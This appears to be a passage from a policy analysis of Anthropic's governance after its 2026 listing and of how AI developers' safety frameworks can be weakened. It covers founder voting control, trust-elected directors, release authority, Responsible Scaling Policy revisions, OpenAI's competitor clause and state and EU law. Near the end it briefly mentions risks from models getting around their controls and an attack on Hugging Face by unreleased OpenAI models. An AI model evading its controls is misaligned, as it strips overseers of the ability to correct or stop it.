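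An empty seventh seat could be worse for the trust. The committee can refuse the trustees' nominees, which would leave three directors on each side. If the listing certificate preserved Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote, the founders would win if the board split evenly over a model's release.

There is also a reasonable case for the condition. Without it, a few trustees who had never run an AI company could replace four directors and, through them, dismiss the chief executive. Fried and Reiter would see a danger of repeating OpenAI's 2023 crisis. A jointly chosen seventh director makes such a sudden change much less likely, because the trustees would have to persuade at least one person the founders had also accepted. They might succeed if the evidence of danger were strong.

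The trustees had changed again by the time of the listing. Lichtenberg lists four: Neil Buddy Shah, the chair; Richard Fontaine; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes the trust as advising Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. Stubbs should be able to question technical evidence, but none of the four has made a career in AI safety.

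### Who must agree to change the certificate

A bidder could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the structure could hinder unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. While Class F exists, a hostile takeover is therefore not a practical threat to the trust or to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), and any threat would have to come from the people who already have power.

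Delaware's default rules give a minimum list of those who must agree to each change. The certificate can ask for more.

| Change | Board | Stockholders, under Delaware's default rules |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's right to elect directors | Must propose it | A majority of the votes, which the founders have, and the trust as the only holder of Class T |
| The stated public benefit | Must propose it | A majority of the votes |
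| PBC status | Must propose it | A majority of the votes |
| The founders' 50.1% | Must propose it | A majority of the votes, and Founder LLC as the only holder of Class F |

Under these defaults, the founders and the trust, acting together, could make every one of the changes even if all other holders objected. Their directors would have at least six of the seven board votes, Class F alone has a majority of the stockholder votes, and each side could give its own class consent. Class A holders would have no separate veto because, under the narrow reading of class rights in the Fox case, neither the trust's powers nor the duty to weigh the public benefit is a special right of Class A.

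Anthropic's certificate probably requires more than this. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, and the employees' Class E stock exists to vote on a few such questions. According to Business Standard, The Information described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. If those votes matter only when the founders and the trust disagree, they would not stop the two from acting together. But the employees could protect the mission from both the founders and the trust if some changes always need their consent.

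On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can also act against the trust if the employees support them. This changes Fried and Reiter's argument about the stockholders' "kill switch". In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) presented their research as a warning about investors. By the time of the listing, however, outside investors could not win a general vote, and the people who worked at Anthropic were best placed to overrule the trustees.

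Employees may be better judges of a safety dispute than fund managers, because some of them will have seen the test results. The employees with the most Class E votes have also promised a lot of stock to charity, so they personally lose less when the share price falls. But their charities would still lose money, and staff who dislike a delay might support the founders for the same mixture of reasons that led OpenAI's staff to support Altman.

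The trust may have even less power to protect Anthropic's PBC status. Under the default rules, the founders could by themselves supply the stockholder vote needed to drop that status, and their three directors and the seventh director would form a board majority. The trust could block them only if the certificate expressly gave it a veto. The OpenAI Foundation has such a veto over any amendment to the article that contains OpenAI's public benefit.

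The board vote required to change the trust's rights matters far more to the trust's safety than whether a newspaper counts three or four directors as the trust's. The 2024 certificate required 75% of the board to approve such a change. If that requirement survived the listing, the trust's three directors can still block a change without the seventh director's support. If it did not, they can be outvoted four to three.

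Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. KSL reports that if someone who isn't bound by the mission acquires the share, directors must still follow the certificate's provisions on the public benefit purpose. They would still have to balance that purpose against other interests, but the new holder could choose directors who thought the balance favored faster releases.

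### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL names its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, but does not describe its powers. Narasimhan's company, Novartis, has to test each drug and convince regulators before selling it, so he has useful experience for judging a model that its developers are keen to release.

Neither man's experience shows whether the committee can overrule managers. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

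Four directors, a majority of Anthropic's board, can still delay or stop a model's release, because Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. But without a rule that certain releases need board approval, the managers mostly decide what reaches the board, and directors may learn about a danger only after the release, when there is little left for them to decide.

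A committee recommendation would help the trust's directors make their case, but the committee might not be able to do more than recommend. If its powers come only from a board resolution, the founders would need only the seventh director's vote, and not Class F, to reduce them.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pursuing the public benefit may lead it to postpone or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to stockholders, according to NDTV Profit. An investor who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim to be surprised if the company held back a model.

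Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but does not intend to slow development by itself. He reads its central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A board that accepts that claim will see almost any long delay as a threat to the company's survival, and could argue that releasing the model serves both the mission and the stockholders.

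### What investors paid

*Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) records that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18. The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78, and investors reportedly asked for about seven times as many shares as were on offer. Trading began on November 19, and the stock closed that day near $97, up about 17%.

The offering price valued Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares at about $1.4 trillion, well above the company's $965 billion valuation in May. Founder control and a trust that elects directors did not prevent a successful sale, but they could still have lowered the price. A governance discount of 2% would have been about $1.70 a share, which is too small to detect in one offering when the price range published by the company and its bankers was $8 wide.

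An investor could isolate the charter's effect only by comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company, with the same models, that had an ordinary certificate of incorporation. Existing companies differ from Anthropic in growth, products and losses. The reported demand is an equally poor guide, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want, and some funds may have bought simply to avoid missing a very large new stock.

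Figures on earlier offerings have a similar problem. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may help these companies, but founders can also demand more control when investors are eager to buy. If stronger companies are therefore more likely to have unequal votes, their returns are weak evidence of the votes' effect.

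A price gap between Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares would come closer to measuring the value of a vote, since both classes have the same economic rights. But Class N is not listed, and a Class A vote that cannot change an election may be worth almost nothing. The gap also wouldn't show how investors value the trust, because the trust affects both classes alike.

Mowshowitz gives an example of news that did seem to move the company's value. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was 45% higher than the quarter before, but prediction markets on its valuation fell by about 4% because traders had wanted more. That drop is larger than many plausible estimates of a governance discount.

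Even a clean measurement would show only what the arrangements were worth to stockholders. Investors might have paid more because they expected the founders to overrule an overcautious trust, which would be a bad sign for safety oversight. They might also have paid more because they thought careful releases would win customers and avoid lawsuits, and the $83 price is consistent with either explanation.

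### A lawsuit for $2 million

The listing made one kind of outside scrutiny much cheaper. The $2 million threshold for suing over a PBC's balancing duty now applies to Anthropic in place of the 2% one. At the offering price, stockholders need:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 shares

Before the listing, holders needed 2% of Anthropic, which was worth about $19 billion at its May valuation. At the first-day close of about $97, they need only 20,619 shares, worth about $2 million. Holders can combine their shares, so a hundred people with 241 shares each would have qualified at $83 a share.

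Some directors could meet the threshold alone. Financial Express reports that Liddell had expressed interest in buying $3 million of shares, or about 36,000 at $83 each.

A group of worried employees or a charity might now have standing to sue over an unsafe release, but investors who think Anthropic is too cautious might also have standing to sue. Both would struggle to win against informed, disinterested directors. A failed suit can still bring out useful documents, as Musk's case against OpenAI did. Directors who expect this have some reason to keep a careful record of why they released a model.

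### Insulation and accountability

The best financial argument for giving the founders the votes is that they gain less from an unsafe release than an ordinary investor with the same number of shares. The seven own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and have pledged 80% of that to charity, so they expect to keep about 2% of the company. In the earlier example, where abolishing a safety committee made stockholders $15 billion richer, the founders would together keep about $300 million. That is still a lot of money, but public investors would receive most of the $15 billion and have not pledged any of it.

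The founders also have motives besides money. They might want to reach a scientific goal first, or sincerely believe that the world is safer if Anthropic leads. Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley can become so sure they are working for humanity that they fail to ask the right questions about public benefit. Shielding such people from investors does not make them more likely to notice a mistake.

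In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit. Tallarita's earlier standard was that a company must constrain both its investors and its executives. The listing certificate constrains investors severely but the founders only in part. The trust can supply three votes against the founders, and the company needs a seventh director whom both sides accept.

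Frazier called Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting governance experiments he had seen, but told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential work was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The listing makes the company's governance depend on the character of the founders and their employees as well. Even good trustees can be outvoted, and the founders could remain in control long after giving away most of their stock, even if they turn out to be bad stewards.

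Gadinis puts more weight on disclosure. He told the Associated Press that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as Anthropic's other mechanisms, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. Listing does improve disclosure, since Anthropic has to report amendments to its certificate and outsiders will no longer depend on a few people who order copies from Delaware. But investors ask mostly about things that affect the share price, and a financial report need not mention a board discussion of a dangerous model.

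The share price can also put pressure on the founders without a vote. Anthropic's employees can now see each day how much money a delay has cost them, and the founders' 50.1% won't stop those who would rather work for a faster competitor from leaving.

Fixed costs also make a long delay harder. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $67 billion. It has enough cash to survive a pause, but it would have to keep paying for computing without revenue from the unreleased model that was supposed to help cover the bill.

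## Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite without a shareholder vote

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation determines who elects its directors, but employees use the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to decide whether a model is ready for release. OpenAI's main equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. These frameworks guide daily decisions more directly than any certificate or trust agreement, and they are the easiest to change. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023 and eight more by July 2026, five of them within five months.

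### Who can change a framework

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.0), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees can argue against a change but cannot veto it. If the directors ignore them, the trustees can replace the directors they elected, but probably only after the change has taken effect.

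The public gets little warning of changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, committed the company to publishing changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 lets it publish them on the same day, and was itself published on the day it took effect, February 24, 2026. Anthropic keeps old versions online and logs the differences. The list of versions in Anthropic (2026) also links to marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, but not for version 3.0, which replaced nearly the whole text.

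OpenAI has two safety frameworks, the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which is meant to satisfy California and European law. The internal Safety Advisory Group or any of several executives can propose a change to the second framework, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board, and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, "for oversight". It then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

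The framework provides for OpenAI to present updates to the SSC, but does not require OpenAI to get the committee's approval or to present an update before it takes effect. In September 2024, OpenAI said the SSC would approve its new safety framework. The unpublished contract that gives the SSC a say over safety decisions may also cover framework changes, which would give the committee more power than the framework suggests.

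### What Anthropic had promised

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under one of its rules, if tests could not rule out that a model would significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which cover both misuse by customers and theft of the model.

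If Anthropic could not apply ASL-3 immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were also inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place.

The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace the exception's history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it with a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the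 world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Williams and Freund point out that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But many people read the pledge to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. The pledge's original wording was indirect. According to PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safeguards fall behind.

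Anthropic had also relaxed a security requirement shortly before it had to meet it. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of its safety framework narrowed the group of company insiders whose theft attempts the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released the first model to which it applied ASL-3. It said the danger at this level came mainly from misuse by large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This may be correct, but Anthropic could make the change without approval from anyone outside the company.

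### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic said its main reason for the 2026 rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses to install safeguards and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

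In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also described several practical difficulties. The company had expected that when a model reached a threshold, it could clearly show governments that the model was dangerous. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Federal politics had also turned toward competitiveness and growth.

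The next levels of safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The announcement cites a RAND report which found that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

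Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also justified the rewrite by pointing to managers' incentives. If crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive pause, managers have a reason to conclude that their model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund refer readers to a longer explanation by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The new policy replaces the general pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. Most concern a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

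| Situation | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot make a dangerous model safe enough | Restrict the model and pause training of equal or stronger ones | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | The same | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
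| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | The same | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, after acknowledging the overall risk | No promise to delay |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No specific promise | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

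Anthropic has promised to delay mainly when it is well ahead or its competitors are also being careful, which is when a delay would hurt it least. It has made no such promise for a close race against a careless developer, the situation it says it expects. The requirement that every competitor have strong safeguards is also hard to meet. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only about a third of the time.

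Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to set strict requirements for future models, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now sets weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop theft by foreign governments used to be a requirement for some future models and is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

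Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use, and it promised to maintain at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Under new disclosure rules, it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and its riskier internal ones, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals on which Anthropic will grade itself, though the company says they are not hard commitments. An outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

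### What the board and the trustees got

Version 3.0 gave the trustees one new power. Managers may argue that a risky model adds little danger because other companies' models create the danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report. This is the closest Anthropic's published rules come to giving the trustees direct power to stop a model.

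The trustees' power to approve a report has several weaknesses. The managers who prepare the report also first judge whether the argument played a major role. The trustees don't approve releases, and between reports Anthropic can release a much more capable model and publish only a discussion of how it changes the risks. The board can also remove the trustees' right of approval after consulting them, because that right comes from the policy.

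Version 3.0 slightly weakened the trustees' role in ordinary cases. Version 2.1 required managers who had decided to go ahead under ASL-3 to share the decision with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.0, they share it "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, so trustees may not be able to object until after the company has acted.

Later amendments gave the trustees better information. According to the change log in version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic published in July 2026, an April amendment let the LTBT request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The LTBT also became entitled to regular briefings. In July, however, Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete report. It must now go to at least 200 employees, and other staff get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its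 growth and the sensitivity of some information, but fewer people can now notice if a redaction hides something important.

Another amendment in April made explicit that Anthropic may pause in situations the policy does not cover, which it had always been free to do. In the July text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in such situations, but nobody can hold managers to a promise to consider something.

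Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 does not mention what the trustees advised or how the directors voted. The trustees may have opposed the change and failed to stop it, or they may have agreed with managers that the old pledge had become unrealistic, a view that people who care about safety could hold.

### Was it better to admit it?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the third because, in their view, pausing would have meant falling behind, and the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, writing that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but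 he also thinks breaking a promise officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later.

This defense is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused. But the pledge could have made a pause more likely, since breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, because companies do not give up revenue without a serious reason. Releasing a model with a Risk Report that discloses a high level of risk would attract much less attention than a pause.

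The company could also have replaced the pledge with a firmer commitment. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve any release above a certain capability level. Board approval would have added little burden and given the directors a written role in releases. Kevin Frazier could not find such a role in Anthropic's prospectus.

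### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to do four things before or when it used the clause:

- check carefully that the dangers really are different from before
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements
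- satisfy itself that the change adds little to the total danger of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The trigger is narrower than Anthropic's old exception because a competitor must already have released something. The public acknowledgment is also valuable because it would let outsiders examine the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

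The condition about overall risk does not limit the combined effect of several developers relaxing their safeguards. Suppose a careless competitor's model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Five developers could each plausibly say that they had not meaningfully increased the overall risk, even though together they had doubled it. The last condition does not prevent this, because it compares OpenAI's safeguards with the careless competitor's, not with OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met all four conditions.

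Other developers' frameworks also let them relax safeguards in response to competitors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A competitor's release can therefore take a Meta model out of that level, since a model does not uniquely enable an attack that another available model also enables.

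The Decoder notes that OpenAI's update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. That timing is consistent with competition already affecting its safety work, though a company could also write such a clause to prepare for a situation it expects. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change in the same update that made disinformation testing voluntary.

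Competition at first encouraged companies to adopt safety frameworks. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that eventually did. Companies could easily copy a framework while its demanding requirements applied only to future models. As those models got closer, the exceptions became more prominent. Williams and Freund now worry that competitors will follow Anthropic again by weakening their promises, but won't copy its Risk Reports.

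### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so formally it had not weakened anything. But Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, and points out that California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the new one.

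The Frontier Governance Framework, which the law can enforce, lacks several promises that OpenAI made in its older Preparedness Framework. Under the older framework, OpenAI is supposed to stop further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability, while the newer one mainly restricts deployment. The older framework also commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, but the newer one provides only that OpenAI "may" seek their input. Models that OpenAI uses internally are covered by the older framework, and by the newer one only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around its controls. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from models that OpenAI had not released.

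The new document is stricter in other respects. It has no clause about competitors, and it covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three main risk categories. European rules require developers to address manipulation, so OpenAI had to restore a subject it had moved out of its voluntary framework. Its coverage is still thin, because OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, which it expects to address mostly by monitoring models after release.

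OpenAI has had the opposite problem from Anthropic, changing its Preparedness Framework too rarely. Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework still did not mention the company's new structure or the SSC's power to halt a release.

The framework also lacked safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had planned to add these before any of its models reached that level. After its preliminary finding about Astra in August 2026, it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. According to Not For Private Gain, it then classified Astra as critical and prepared to release it without updating the framework. The company took precautions, including isolated test environments and additional monitoring, but it was choosing them under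 commercial pressure, which a framework written in advance is supposed to avoid.

### How investors and customers reacted

No investor in either company appears to have publicly objected to these changes. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion about two weeks before it dropped the pledge, and at $965 billion three months after. Its revenue was growing so fast that we can infer almost nothing from the increase about how investors saw the policy. In theory, they should have welcomed the end of the pledge, since pausing would mean giving up revenue to benefit people who mostly own no stock.

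Customers' reaction to the framework change is harder to judge because Anthropic was in a much more visible dispute the same week. It refused the Pentagon's demand that it lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's App Store. Many consumers evidently respond to a company's principles when a conflict is simple and in the news, but a change to the conditions for pausing a future model is hard to follow and unlikely to affect the product they are using.

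The people who did react were mainly AI safety researchers and writers, and they had some effect. Anthropic says it made the April clarifications about pausing after readers pointed out unclear language in version 3.0, but it did not restore the pledge.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue.

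Under SB 53, a company can weaken its safety framework but must explain the change, though the explanation may come after it has released a model under the weaker rules. OpenAI's promise to publish changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days only meets the legal minimum, while Anthropic's promise to publish changes to its policy by the day they take effect goes further. xAI dropped its benefit status without any public notice, but the law would not let a large developer change its safety framework that way.

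New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's approach and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have limited how far companies could weaken their frameworks. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, and the final law relies on disclosure.

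Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits. An auditor may catch a company that ignores its own framework, which readers of the published document usually cannot do. But auditors check compliance with the current framework, so managers who expect to fail can weaken it or withdraw commitments first.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a legal minimum. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies say. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, and companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office any changes to their frameworks within five business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

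A company that weakened its framework too far could therefore break European law, even if it had announced the change properly. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI, at its third-quarter revenue rate of about $40 billion a year, that would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so the minimum standard depends on how willing the AI Office is to reject a company's definition. The office has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

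President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that signed it could still weaken its safety framework and would face embarrassment at most.

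These laws also give companies a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of the documents that regulators can enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic calls its document the Frontier Compliance Framework and presents its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company risks a penalty if it breaks a promise to pause that it made in its compliance document, but it can usually withdraw the same promise from a voluntary policy without a penalty.

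SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on an older law against misleading the public. A company that ignores a promise still on its website could be liable under either law. It can reduce that risk by keeping the promise or by deleting it, which usually costs less.
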